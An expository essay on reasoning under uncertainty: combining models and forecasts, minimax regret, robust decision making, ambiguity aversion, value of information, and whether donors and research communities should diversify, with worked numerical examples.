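Each model's weight is one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose we estimate from the record of similar charities that a grant will save 10 lives, with an uncertainty of 5, and from a speculative calculation that it will save 10,000, with an uncertainty of 10,000. The first model has 4 million times the weight of the second, so the combined estimate is 10.0025 lives, and we don't have to assume that the larger estimate is impossible to get this result.

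Beckstead found a case where the formula gives a strange result. One model estimates a value of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another estimates 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The formula combines them into an estimate of about 1,089. If either model's standard deviation is accurate, this is almost certainly wrong, because it is 9 standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second. Karnofsky defended the result because the first model has a much smaller standard deviation. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that when two models with such small standard deviations differ this much, one of them must be badly wrong. If each is equally likely to be the right one, the expected value is 5,500.

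The disagreement is about what a set of models represents. Karnofsky treats them as sources of information about one quantity, like several thermometers in a room, so an imprecise one should count for less. Beckstead's alternative treats them as rival theories, only one of which is true, so each one's conclusion counts in proportion to its probability. Real decisions often involve both kinds of models. Expert opinion and a cost calculation can both be partly right about a charity, but two incompatible theories of how a disease spreads can't both be right.

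The formula also has to account for how much the models overlap. Suppose two equally uncertain models give values of 10 and 100, so the combined estimate is 55. Adding a slight variation of the first model lowers the estimate to about 40, although the variation provides almost no new information. Karnofsky later added a note that the formula assumes uncorrelated errors and linked to a version that allows for correlation.

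Cotton-Barratt also noticed that a worked example used medians where the text referred to expected values. In the most optimistic model, the median was about 22,500 and the mean about 156 billion. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem and added a disclaimer, but pointed out that the main result still held. When he combined this model with two more modest ones, the mean was only 5,289. He never proposed using the formula for actual decisions, and said the model might be badly flawed.

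In practice, someone has to guess each uᵢ, which may be no easier than guessing the probabilities in a chain. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky himself saw serious difficulties in making such adjustments explicitly. It is about the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated. If ten charities each save 10 lives but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, the charity with the highest estimate will appear to save nearly 18 on average.

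GiveWell has since chosen a simpler remedy. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* responds to critics who wanted GiveWell to model uncertainty more explicitly. GiveWell thinks it mostly avoids the curse by adjusting important inputs sceptically, but admits that it hasn't always done this. It plans to check more routinely how much its results depend on particular assumptions.

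### Does combining forecasts work?

Karnofsky also made the empirical claim that cluster thinking resembles the methods of successful forecasters. He cited Silver, who had written about the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Silver considered himself a fox and worried whenever his forecasts differed radically from those of his competitors.

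There is good evidence that combining forecasts improves accuracy. The M4 competition of 2018 compared methods for forecasting 100,000 series of figures, such as monthly sales. Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos reported in *The M4 Competition* (2018) that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical techniques. The winner combined a statistical method with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, which was itself an average of three simple methods.

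Tetlock's own results are more mixed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he followed the predictions of 284 experts over many years and found that foxes did better than hedgehogs. Drawing on many perspectives, as foxes do, seems to help human judges, but a single crude statistical rule, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than both groups.

Later work by Tetlock's team suggests that combining views can justify a bolder conclusion than any one view supports. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, averaged many people's forecasts and then moved the result away from 50%. This makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters begin at even odds, learn separate facts, and each arrive at 70%. Someone who knew both facts would have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Karnofsky's method, by contrast,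 usually pulls a decision towards the normal one.

Combining forecasts also works for language models. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this median and the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people, although with so few questions they could have missed a moderate difference.

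### From forecasts to choices

These studies measure how close a forecast is to the truth, but a donor wants to know which action to take. The M6 competition of 2022–23 tested both forecasts and decisions by asking teams to predict how 100 financial assets would perform and to invest in them. *The M6 Forecasting Competition* (Makridakis and colleagues, 2023) found only a limited connection between teams' forecasts and their investments. Financial markets are an unusually hard test, but the result shows that people can make a forecast and then fail to use it well.

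The decision can also depend on whether people combine the probabilities themselves or the choices each one implies. Suppose a town has three models of whether a dam will fail this week. Two put the chance at 0.1% and the third at 10%. Evacuating would cost 1 million euros and would prevent losses of 50 million if the dam failed, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%. Two of the three estimates are below 2%, so following the majority would keep everyone at home. But the average of the three probabilities is 3.4%, which makes the expected loss 1.7 million euros, so the town should evacuate.

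Forecasting research mostly supports combining the probabilities. It gives little support to voting on the actions, because a vote leaves out how much is at stake in each model. Karnofsky's version is better than a simple vote, since he would consider how reliable the third model is. With two sound models and a careless third one, the town should give the third less weight, and if that weight falls below about 19%, staying is the better choice. This weighting still takes account of the 50 million euros. A cap set without regard to the size of the loss would produce the failures Wiblin feared.

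Competition organisers can also find out which methods were accurate last time and how their errors were related, which most donors cannot do. Nobody has a record of past forecasts about space colonisation, so the weights are guesses. When models disagree sharply, Cotton-Barratt's advice to go back over the assumptions and find out why is probably more useful than any formula. He also warns that agreement between models proves little if somebody adjusted them until they agreed.

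### Errors in lists of scenarios

Karnofsky's distinction is independent of the one between sequential and portfolio reasoning, although Levin borrowed his terms for a distinction close to the second. The four-term formula for a partial win is a single model, so using it to reach a decision is sequence thinking. It is also portfolio reasoning, because the formula includes what the win adds both when the harder step happens and when it doesn't. A foundation could instead consult a doctor, an economist and a historian, each of whom might ask only whether village health workers are necessary for a vaccine to succeed. The foundation would be using cluster thinking but would still overlook the bed nets.

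Adding scenarios therefore doesn't protect against a bad model, and long lists of scenarios have errors of their own, such as double counting. Suppose the foundation thinks the vaccine trial has a 90% chance of failing, and there is a 20% chance of a war, which would certainly stop the trial. The health workers add 8 percentage points to the chance of controlling the disease if the trial fails in peacetime, but only 2 points in a war. An adviser who lists "the trial fails" and "war" as separate scenarios might add 90% of 8 to 20% of 2 and get 7.6 points. But the 90% already includes the wars, so the chance that the trial fails in peacetime is only 70%. The right sum is 70% of 8 plus 20% of 2, or 6 points.

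*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that listing ways to succeed can also produce the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, an estimate that is too high. Suppose there are ten independent routes by which a project might do good, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one works is a little under 10%. If supporters are uncomfortable with numbers as low as 1% and give each route 5%, they will get about 40%. They can raise the total further by splitting one route into several. Kaufman gives a related example of people who put the chance of a war at 50% but also give 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China. Unless they think that either war would always mean both, the chance of some war must be higher than 50%.

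Vivid stories mislead people because the details that make them memorable also make them less likely, as in the story about Poland. Suppose somebody describes how a flood, a change of minister and a bankrupt supplier would together make a grant raise the chance of success by 60 percentage points. If listeners give the story a probability of 5%, it adds 3 points to their estimate of the grant's value. If its real probability is 0.1%, it should add only 0.06. The adviser could instead ask about a broader scenario, such as any failure of the main supplier. That scenario is more probable and easier to compare with past cases, but the grant may add less in a typical supplier failure, so the adviser has to estimate its value again.

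Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. The scenarios should not overlap, and their probabilities should add up to 100%, including a share for outcomes that nobody has described. People tend to make that share too small, as the incomplete diagrams of car faults showed. They also have to estimate what the grant would be worth in those outcomes, and assuming it would be useless is as much a guess as assuming it would help.

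## Should an option that does fairly well in many scenarios beat one that does best in a few?

Once we have a good list of scenarios, we still need a rule for combining them. The calculations so far have used expected value, which sums over all the scenarios and gives an option no extra credit for doing well in many of them instead of a few.

Suppose a foundation is preparing for the next outbreak of a disease, which may involve a new strain. Option X is a stock of medicine that would save 100 lives if the new strain arrives and none otherwise. Option Y is hospital equipment that costs the same and would save 30 lives either way. If the new strain has probability p, X saves 100p lives in expectation and Y saves 30, so X is better if p is above 30%. At 40%, X is the better choice even though it will probably save nobody. A foundation that uses portfolio reasoning has to count the scenarios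 in which X fails, but it may still choose X, the narrower option.

The feeling that an option deserves extra credit for doing fairly well in many scenarios may come from choices about money. A poor household would rather have 30,000 euros for certain than a 40% chance of 100,000, because the first few thousand matter most. If the value of money to the household grows with its square root, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance is above about 55%. This is a reason to add up the value of the money instead of the euros, but the rule can stay the same. Lives don't need this adjustment, because the hundredth is worth as much as the first.

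### When the probability is only a range

Now suppose the experts agree only that p lies between 10% and 50%. The expected value of X could be anything from 10 to 50 lives, so the foundation can't tell whether it exceeds 30 until somebody picks a value for p. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

Under maximin, the foundation picks the option whose worst outcome is better. Under worst-case expected value, it calculates each option's expected value at the least favourable probability in the range, which for X is 10%. Under minimax regret, it picks the option whose largest regret is smaller. An option's regret in a scenario is the difference between its value and that of the best option available there. Y saves 70 fewer lives than X if the new strain arrives, and X saves 30 fewer than Y if it doesn't.

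| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst outcome) | 0 | 30 | Y |
| Worst-case expected value | 10 | 30 | Y |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 30 | 70 | X |

The same thing happens in the vaccine campaign. The bottling line adds 50 percentage points to the chance of controlling the disease if the vaccine passes its trial and nothing if it fails. The health workers add 30 points if it passes and 8 if it fails. The largest regret is 8 points for the line and 20 for the health workers, so the line is the minimax-regret choice. It would still be the choice if the vaccine had a 10% chance of passing, even though the line's expected value would then be 5 points and the health workers' 10.2.

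Concern about uncertainty doesn't by itself favour portfolio reasoning. A foundation that fears the worst outcome will want an option that helps in every scenario, but one that fears missing a large gain may prefer the bottling line, even though it is useless unless the harder step happens.

Under minimax regret, the choice between X and Y can also depend, strangely, on an option that the foundation would never take. Suppose there is a third option, Z, a drug that would save 80 lives if the new strain doesn't arrive but kill 500 people if it does. Z is a bad choice at every probability in the range. But it raises the best result without the new strain from 30 lives to 80, so X's largest regret rises from 30 to 80, while Y's stays at 70. Under this rule, the foundation should now switch from X to Y.

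Counting scenarios is no safer. With two scenarios and equal weights, X is worth 50 and Y 30. If the foundation splits "no new strain" into four kinds of ordinary outbreak and weights all five scenarios equally, X is worth only 20 and Y is best in four scenarios out of five, although nothing about the disease has changed. Saying that an option does well in most scenarios therefore means little without a reason for dividing the scenarios that way.

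### Robust decision making

Planners often can't agree on even a range of probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method for these cases at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They use the term deep uncertainty for situations where analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes.

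In robust decision making, planners start with a proposed plan and look for futures in which it fails, whereas the usual approach is to agree on the probabilities first and then choose the best plan. An option is robust if its regret is small across a wide range of plausible futures and under different people's values. This differs from minimax regret because a single bad future doesn't determine the choice. Lempert and colleagues note that L. J. Savage, the statistician who proposed minimax regret, had already pointed out that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters.

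The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which helps manage the river, began exploring these methods in a 2012 study of it, according to the DMDU Society's *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The planners took the following steps.

1. **Describe the decision.** The Bureau and seven states listed what they could do, what they couldn't control and what they wanted. One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.
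2. **Test the present plan in many futures.** They combined possible river flows with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate. This gave 23,508 futures, and a computer model simulated the river in each one up to 2060.
3. **Find out what the failures have in common.** Present management put the lower part of the river at risk when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and an eight-year drought brought it below 13 million.
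4. **Design better plans and compare them.** The planners put together four packages of measures, such as desalination, reuse of waste water and conservation on farms. In the model, a manager watched the reservoirs and the river, and started the next measure only when they fell below set levels.
5. **Repeat.** The weaknesses of the new plans suggest further plans and further futures to test.

In the futures where the river's flow declined, two packages did the most to keep Lake Mead from running low, at a cost of 5.5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year. A third, with a more environmental focus, protected the lake less well but cost 4.75 to 5.25 billion. The states could see from the analysis what extra reliability would cost, but they still had to choose among the packages themselves. They began work on measures that appeared in several packages and that they were unlikely to regret.

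Later modelling of the same river compared plans that respond to events with two fixed plans. Carrying on as before led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything at once led to high regret in wet ones. The responsive plans did better across the range, although they still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

Lempert and colleagues had found much the same in their own demonstration, on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. None of the fixed strategies they tried was robust. The strategy that did well under four different sets of values was to set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjust policy each year to meet them, within limits on cost. They didn't offer it as advice to governments, because the model was too simple and the people affected had not taken part.

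### Do probabilities come back in?

The Colorado planners started without agreeing on probabilities, but eventually they had to judge whether the chance of a severe decline in flow was above or below roughly 30%. They didn't need a more exact figure. In the later modelling, if the chance was at least that high, the measures under study would probably not be enough, and the states would have to consider larger changes such as water markets.

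The choice of futures can also act as a hidden set of probabilities. If a plan succeeds in 80% of computer-generated futures, that figure depends on how many of them are wet and how many are dry. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* examines this problem for the Colorado River. Analysts often sample river conditions evenly and independently to avoid favouring any forecast. But real conditions may not vary that way, and assuming they do could change which policies look most robust.

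Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise a more general form of this worry. A measure of how many futures an option does well in seems to be a probability measure, which is what deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They think there may be an answer, but they also describe an early use of the method, in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a combination of a tax and technology subsidies. The combination was better if both high damage from climate change and an economy that departs from standard assumptions about how technologies spread were at least moderately likely. That is useful to know, but a government still has to judge how likely each one is.

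Another version of robustness requires only a good enough result. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend deciding what outcome would be satisfactory and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances, which they call robust satisficing. The foundation's choice then depends on what outcome it considers satisfactory. If saving 25 lives is enough, Y always succeeds and X succeeds only against the new strain. If the foundation needs to save 50, Y never succeeds and X sometimes does. Someone who believes that partial wins are worthless has in effect set a very high threshold, so robust satisficing won't change their mind.

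Mogensen and Thorstad suggest defending a "good enough" standard by comparing it with approval voting, in which voters can approve of as many candidates as they like. Each scenario is like a voter who approves of every satisfactory option, and the option with the most approvals wins. But this method doesn't account for how much is at stake in each scenario, which was also the problem with the majority vote in the dam example.

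Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. Entrepreneurs willing to risk a lot for great wealth, or leaders who find the present situation intolerable, may care more about the few scenarios that offer huge gains. Most public bodies also want to limit their losses. So people who disagree about robustness may really be disagreeing about how bad things will be if nothing changes.

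### Is it rational to avoid unknown odds?

The best-known argument for departing from expected value comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black. The other 80 are red or yellow, but nobody knows how many there are of each. You will draw one ball, and first you can choose between two bets:

- 10 euros if the ball is black
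- 10 euros if the ball is red

You are then offered a different pair:

- 10 euros if the ball is black or yellow
- 10 euros if the ball is red or yellow

Ellsberg thought a rational person might choose black in the first pair and "red or yellow" in the second, because those bets have known chances of winning, one third and two thirds. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, since the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. Worst-case expected value explains it. There might be no red balls, so a bet on red has a worst case of 0, while a bet on black is worth 3.33 euros. In the second pair, "red or yellow" is worth 6.67 euros, while "black or yellow" has a worst case of 3.33.

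Its defenders say that nobody knows enough about the red balls to justify a precise probability. The foundation could say the same about the new strain. It has no good reason to prefer 29% to 31%, yet its choice depends on which figure it uses. Karnofsky caps the influence of very uncertain models out of a similar discomfort.

Critics reply with Savage's sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing on either bet in the first pair and 10 euros on either bet in the second, so yellow shouldn't affect the choice. Without yellow, the two pairs are identical. Someone who prefers black in the first pair should therefore prefer it in the second.

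The disagreement sharpens when people learn something between two choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show that a person who avoids unknown odds can then behave inconsistently. Suppose Ben decides by worst-case expected value and holds the "black or yellow" bet. For 10 cents he can switch to a flexible bet that pays 10 euros if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, he learns this and can then bet on either black or red. Ben pays because he plans to choose red, which would give him "red or yellow".

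Then Ben hears that the ball isn't yellow. Black now has a chance of at least one third, because there are 40 black balls and at most 80 red ones, but the chance of red could still be zero. He changes his mind and chooses black. He now has "black or yellow", the bet he started with, and is 10 cents poorer whatever the ball's colour.

If Ben foresees this, he can avoid the loss by refusing to hear whether the ball is yellow. By his rule, committing to "red or yellow" is worth 6.67 euros, but he expects to end up with a bet worth 3.33 euros if he hears the news. He would therefore pay up to 3.33 euros not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refuses to look at free data should be embarrassed.

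He could instead stick to his original plan by force of will, but then a sunk cost affects his choice. Suppose he starts with a bet that pays nothing on yellow, and he can buy a change that makes it pay 10 euros on yellow. If the change costs 3 euros, he will buy it and later bet on red, but if it costs 4 euros, he will decline and later bet on black. In both cases he makes the final choice after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, when the payment no longer affects the odds or what he gains by choosing one colour over the other.

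In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) answered that these results are trade-offs that arise naturally when odds are unknown. Someone in Ben's position has to drop his dislike of unknown odds, let past costs influence him, or sometimes turn down free information. Siniscalchi doesn't think the third is absurd enough to discredit the theory.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation of Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on unknown odds may have arranged them in his own favour, so people are wise to be suspicious. They then carry that suspicion over to an urn that nobody has rigged. If this is right, ambiguity aversion makes sense for a foundation whose opponents can respond to its choice, but much less for one preparing for a virus.

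The charge of inconsistency is strongest against people who expect to learn and choose again, as people running most long projects do. It applies to worst-case expected value and similar rules. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave minimax regret aside, though the example of option Z shows that minimax regret has its own faults. The charge doesn't apply to using robust decision making to find good plans and discover where they fail. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* asks whether such methods should count as new standards of what makes a decision right. A foundation can instead use them to find out which probabilities matter and then choose by expected value.

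### Learning before choosing

The foundation may be able to learn more about the new strain before it chooses. The value of information is the expected value of deciding with the information minus the expected value of deciding without it.

Suppose p is 20%. Without a forecast, the foundation chooses Y and expects to save 30 lives. With a perfect forecast, it would choose X when the strain is coming and Y when it isn't, and would expect to save 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30, or 44 lives. The forecast is therefore worth 14 lives. It is worth 7 at p = 10%, 21 at p = 30%, where the two options are tied, and 15 at p = 50%. So the foundation doesn't have to agree on a probability within the range to know that a perfect forecast is worth at least 7 lives. It may be easier to agree to pay for research than to agree on X or Y.

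Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. If p is 20% and a test is right 80% of the time, a positive result raises the chance of the new strain to 50%, which is high enough to justify switching to X. The test is worth 6.4 lives. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a positive result raises the chance to 27%. The foundation would then choose Y whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

### Paying for the first step only

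The possibility of learning is also the strongest argument for working on an early link in a chain. Suppose a project has two necessary steps. The first costs 1 million euros and succeeds 20% of the time. The second costs 9 million and succeeds 50% of the time. The result is worth 60 million if both succeed, and neither step has any value on its own.

A foundation that commits itself to both steps at the start pays 10 million euros for a 10% chance of 60 million:

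0.2 × 0.5 × 60 − 10 = −4

It should refuse. But if it can wait for the result of the first step, it will pay for the second only when the first has succeeded:

−1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 60 − 9) = +3.2

The project is now worth 3.2 million euros, although its chance of success is still 10%. The difference of 7.2 million is the expected saving from skipping the second step when the first fails, which is 80% of 9 million. To justify the project, the first step would need a 33% chance of success if the foundation had to commit to both steps in advance, but only about 5% if it can stop after a failure.

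The foundation can use the result of the first step to decide whether the second is worth paying for. If the first step fails, the foundation loses 1 million euros but saves 9 million. A sequential adviser may object that the first step is useless without the second, but that is true only of the finished project.

If the steps can be done in either order, the choice affects what the project is worth. Starting with the expensive step would mean spending 9 million before anyone knew whether the cheap one would work, and the project would be worth −3.5 million. Necessary steps that are cheap and likely to fail should usually come first.

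Which step is harder also matters. Suppose the first step has a 50% chance of success and the second 20%, with the same costs and the same 10% chance overall. The project is then worth only 0.5 million euros, because success at the first step is weaker evidence that the whole project will work. People who defend an easy early win often have the harder step still ahead of them, so this argument supports their case less than that of people who can test the harder step cheaply.

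Someone else may have to pay for the second step. If the first step succeeds, continuing is worth 21 million euros, so another donor would have good reason to fund it. The first step is worth its cost if the chance that someone will fund the second is above 24%. How donors should divide the work is a separate question from whether it is worth doing.

### The cost of keeping options open

An option is worth more if it can be changed later without any loss. Lempert and colleagues give the example of a company that launches a product in a test market, then expands if it sells well and withdraws or revises it if it doesn't.

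But waiting usually does some harm. In the two-step project, time spent on the first step might let a competitor get ahead or a disease spread further. The project would still be worth starting if the delay reduced the final result from 60 million euros to 30 million, but not if the result fell below 28 million. The foundation in the outbreak example has less room for delay. If the medicine takes six months to make and the forecast takes five, even a perfect forecast that arrives one month before the outbreak is too late for the foundation to choose X.

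Keeping every option open isn't always wise. Lempert and colleagues point out that inflexibility can force concessions from an opponent, and that some groups will agree to a plan only if it rules out some options. For instance, opponents of a construction project may accept an environmental study if they believe a bad result will stop the work.

They also warn that decision makers can pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice. The opposite failure is to keep going when the plan was to stop. After the first step fails, the staff have jobs to protect and the foundation has a reputation to protect, so they may find reasons to pay for the second step anyway. If the chance of this is more than 44%, the two-step project is no longer worth starting. The foundation can lower that chance by writing down, before it pays for the first step, what result would end the project.

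## Should one person spread their effort, or only the community as a whole?

Someone who uses portfolio reasoning to judge interventions may still put all their money into one, despite what the word "portfolio" suggests. In the vaccine campaign, the second vaccine was worth far more than the bottling line or the health workers when the leading vaccine was unlikely to pass its trial. If all three cost the same and the foundation can afford only one, it should buy the second vaccine. A donor who gives a little to each of twelve projects might still be reasoning sequentially, if they picked every project as a necessary step in the same plan.

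### One donor, one charity

The economist Steven Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that most people should give to only one charity. Someone who gives 100 dollars to the aid organisation CARE has judged that CARE is the best place for the money. That gift will not end hunger, so the same judgement applies to the next 100 dollars. Uncertainty does not change this, because the first gift already reflected the donor's best guess.

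The argument is essentially about slopes. Let V be the total good that two charities do, and let v₁ and v₂ be the good that one more euro does at each. A donor who gives a euros to one and b euros to the other adds approximately

a × v₁ + b × v₂

If the gifts are too small to change v₁ or v₂, and v₁ is larger, moving a euro from the second charity to the first increases the total. Suppose the first charity saves a life for every 4,000 euros and the second for every 5,000. A gift of 20,000 euros saves five lives at the first, four at the second, and four and a half if the donor splits it evenly.

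Landsburg also asks donors who plan to give to CARE today and a cancer charity tomorrow how they would react if he gave 100 dollars to CARE himself. Few would decide that CARE no longer needed their money. But their own gift today does as much for CARE as his would, so it isn't a reason to switch to the cancer charity tomorrow either. He concludes that people who split their giving want the satisfaction of having helped many causes. Marginal Revolution's *Should we diversify our charitable giving?* (2006) quotes Tim Harford drawing the same conclusion. This claim about motives is weaker than the arithmetic. People also split their gifts because several friends asked them to, or because they have never thought about it.

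### Why charity is unlike a share portfolio

Investors hear the opposite advice, which is to spread their money. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed mathematically how combining investments reduces risk. Suppose two shares each have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns are independent. Putting half the money in each keeps the expected return at 5% but lowers the standard deviation to about 14%.

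The investor values that safety because she has to live on the returns. Slate Star Codex's *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014) calls this motive disaster aversion and distinguishes it from the point that the best opportunities in any area run out. A donor's failed gift is not such a disaster. Thousands of other people also give, so splitting one small gift greatly reduces the uncertainty about what this donor achieved but hardly changes the uncertainty about how many people get help.

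Wanting to be sure of having made a difference can even lead to a worse result for everyone else. Suppose a village will have 10 tonnes of grain after a good harvest and none after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. One gift would add 10 tonnes either way. Another would add 1 tonne after a good harvest and 21 after a bad one.

| | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No gift | 10 | 0 |
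| Steady gift | 20 | 10 |
| Variable gift | 11 | 21 |

The steady gift gives the village an even chance of 20 tonnes or 10, and the variable gift an even chance of 21 or 11. The variable gift is better for the village however much it dislikes risk. A donor who looks only at the difference he makes might still choose the steady gift, because the variable one could add only one tonne.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) defends a different kind of caution, which applies to the total good. She thinks a rational person may give less weight to gains that come only when things go well. In one illustration, she squares each probability, so an 80% chance of a gain counts as 64% and a 40% chance as 16%.

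In her main example, a donor has 200 dollars for two charities. Each 100 dollars does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 if it isn't. If each charity has a 50% chance of being effective, the expected good is 3 units however the donor divides the money. The cautious value, however, squares the chance of each additional unit. Giving all the money to one charity guarantees 2 units and has a 50% chance of 2 more, which counts as 25%, so the cautious value is 2.5. If the donor splits the money equally and the charities are independent, 2 units are still guaranteed, but the third has a 75% chance and the fourth a 25% chance, so the cautious value is about 2.63. If it is certain that exactly one of the charities is effective, an equal split guarantees 3 units. If the charities succeed or fail together, splitting gains nothing.

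These figures assume that the rest of the world carries no risk. Buchak points out that if everybody else is giving to charity A, a cautious donor should give all 200 dollars to charity B to hedge the group's bet. So even a donor who accepts her view may have reason to concentrate. Snowden (2019) rejects her view in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, arguing that people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Both agree that diversification makes more sense for very large sums than for a typical individual's gift.

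### When splitting does more good

A large donor can exhaust a charity's best opportunities. Suppose successive millions of euros given to one charity would save 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 lives, and to another 70, 50 and 30. A donor with a few thousand euros should give it all to the first. A donor with 5 million should give 3 million to the first and 2 million to the second, which saves 360 lives, compared with 300 if the first gets everything. The large donor follows Landsburg's rule with each million, but gives to two charities because the best use of the next million changes as each charity receives more.

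The same can happen with much smaller sums if the charity is tiny. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* points out that a new charity cannot grow instantly, however much money it receives. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* mentions that giving to several charities may make it easier to get information from each. That is a good reason to make a few small gifts, but it doesn't justify an equal split, since a charity will probably send its newsletter to anyone who gives 20 euros.

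Coordination can also justify splitting when many donors follow the same advice. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 euros to give. Charity A can vaccinate three children per 100 euros but can use only 500 such gifts, while charity B can vaccinate two and has no limit. If everybody gives to A, 1,500 children get a vaccine and half the money achieves nothing. If everybody gives 50 euros to each charity, 2,500 children get a vaccine.

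The friend whose question prompted *Diversity In Giving* (2011) suggested that when people's choices are correlated, individuals might diversify or choose partly at random. In this example, if each donor tossed a coin to pick a charity, the total would average about 2,480, nearly as good as an even split. But if A publishes a running total, nobody has to diversify or choose at random, because the first 500 donors can give to A and the rest to B.

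### Several approaches to one problem

A community has another reason to spread its effort in research, because nobody may know which approach will work. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Richard Nelson considered when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects with the same aim. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force sought a large technical advance, was very unsure which alternative was best, and could build prototypes for little compared with the cost of the whole system. According to RAND's summary of the memorandum, it may even make sense to develop several systems completely and test them all before choosing one to manufacture. Nelson developed the argument in a journal article in 1961.

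Suppose n approaches are independent, each costs c and has probability p of solving the problem, and a solution is worth V. The last approach is worth paying for if

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × V > c

Suppose success is worth V = 100 million euros and each approach costs c = 5 million. If each has a p = 20% chance of success, the first adds 20 million in expected value, the second 16 million, the seventh 5.2 million and the eighth 4.2 million, so the funder should back seven. If p is 50%, four are enough. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, also found that more approaches are worth supporting when each is less likely to succeed. This stops being true when p is very low. At 4%, even the first approach adds only 4 million, which is less than it costs.

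The funder could instead try the seven approaches one at a time and stop at the first success. The chance that one of them works is still 79%, but the expected cost falls from 35 million euros to about 20 million. However, if each attempt takes two years, the funder might wait fourteen years for an answer. Scherer found that combining parallel and successive attempts can earn more than either alone, though sometimes only slightly more.

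An air force can pay for all seven approaches, but an engineer who gave a seventh of her week to each would probably never learn enough about any of them. The community can still cover many approaches if each person works on one and the work is divided well. A planner can arrange this, but people who choose for themselves may crowd into the same approaches. *The simple economics of research portfolios* observes that many possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge.

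Suppose two teams are competing for a prize. One known method has a 50% chance of working and another has a 30% chance, independently of the first. If both teams use the better method, the community has a 50% chance of a solution, and each team has a 25% chance of the prize. If one team switches, the community's chance rises to 65%, but that team's chance of the prize falls to 22.5%. It has a 15% chance that only its method works, plus half of the 15% chance that both work, since it must then finish first. Neither team therefore gains by switching, and a funder who wants both methods tried may have to pay researchers for trying the neglected one, whether or not they win.

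In 2017 the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna applied the idea to her own field in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Research groups were trying to make future AI systems safe without knowing how those systems would work. Groups that expected them to resemble existing ones favoured experiments, while groups that did not, such as MIRI, favoured theory. The groups also disagreed about whether to define a safe goal directly or have a system learn it from people, and whether to plan for a single agent or for many separately trained parts.

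Krakovna wanted the field as a whole to cover the reasonable combinations of these assumptions. She thought MIRI's controversial research was quite useful because no other group was exploring its combination. She also mentioned the idea of awarding grants by lottery among proposals that passed a quality check.

Spreading teams across different assumptions is valuable when teams that share an assumption would all fail if it were false. But the value of adding a team depends on how likely its assumption is, as well as how few people are already working under it. Suppose ten teams work under an assumption that is 50% likely, and each team has an independent 20% chance of success if it is true. An eleventh team would add about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a solution. If that team instead worked alone under an assumption that is 10% likely, with the same chance of success if it is true,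 it would add 2 points. If that assumption were only 5% likely, the team would add 1 point, so it would do slightly better to join the other ten.

### When rival methods become steps

Approaches that begin as substitutes may later become complements. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, needed uranium made up mostly of the isotope uranium-235, which is less than 1% of natural uranium. Nobody knew which method of separating it would work on a large scale, so the project built more than one huge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Y-12 used magnets, and K-25 pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers. At first the two methods were substitutes for making bomb material.

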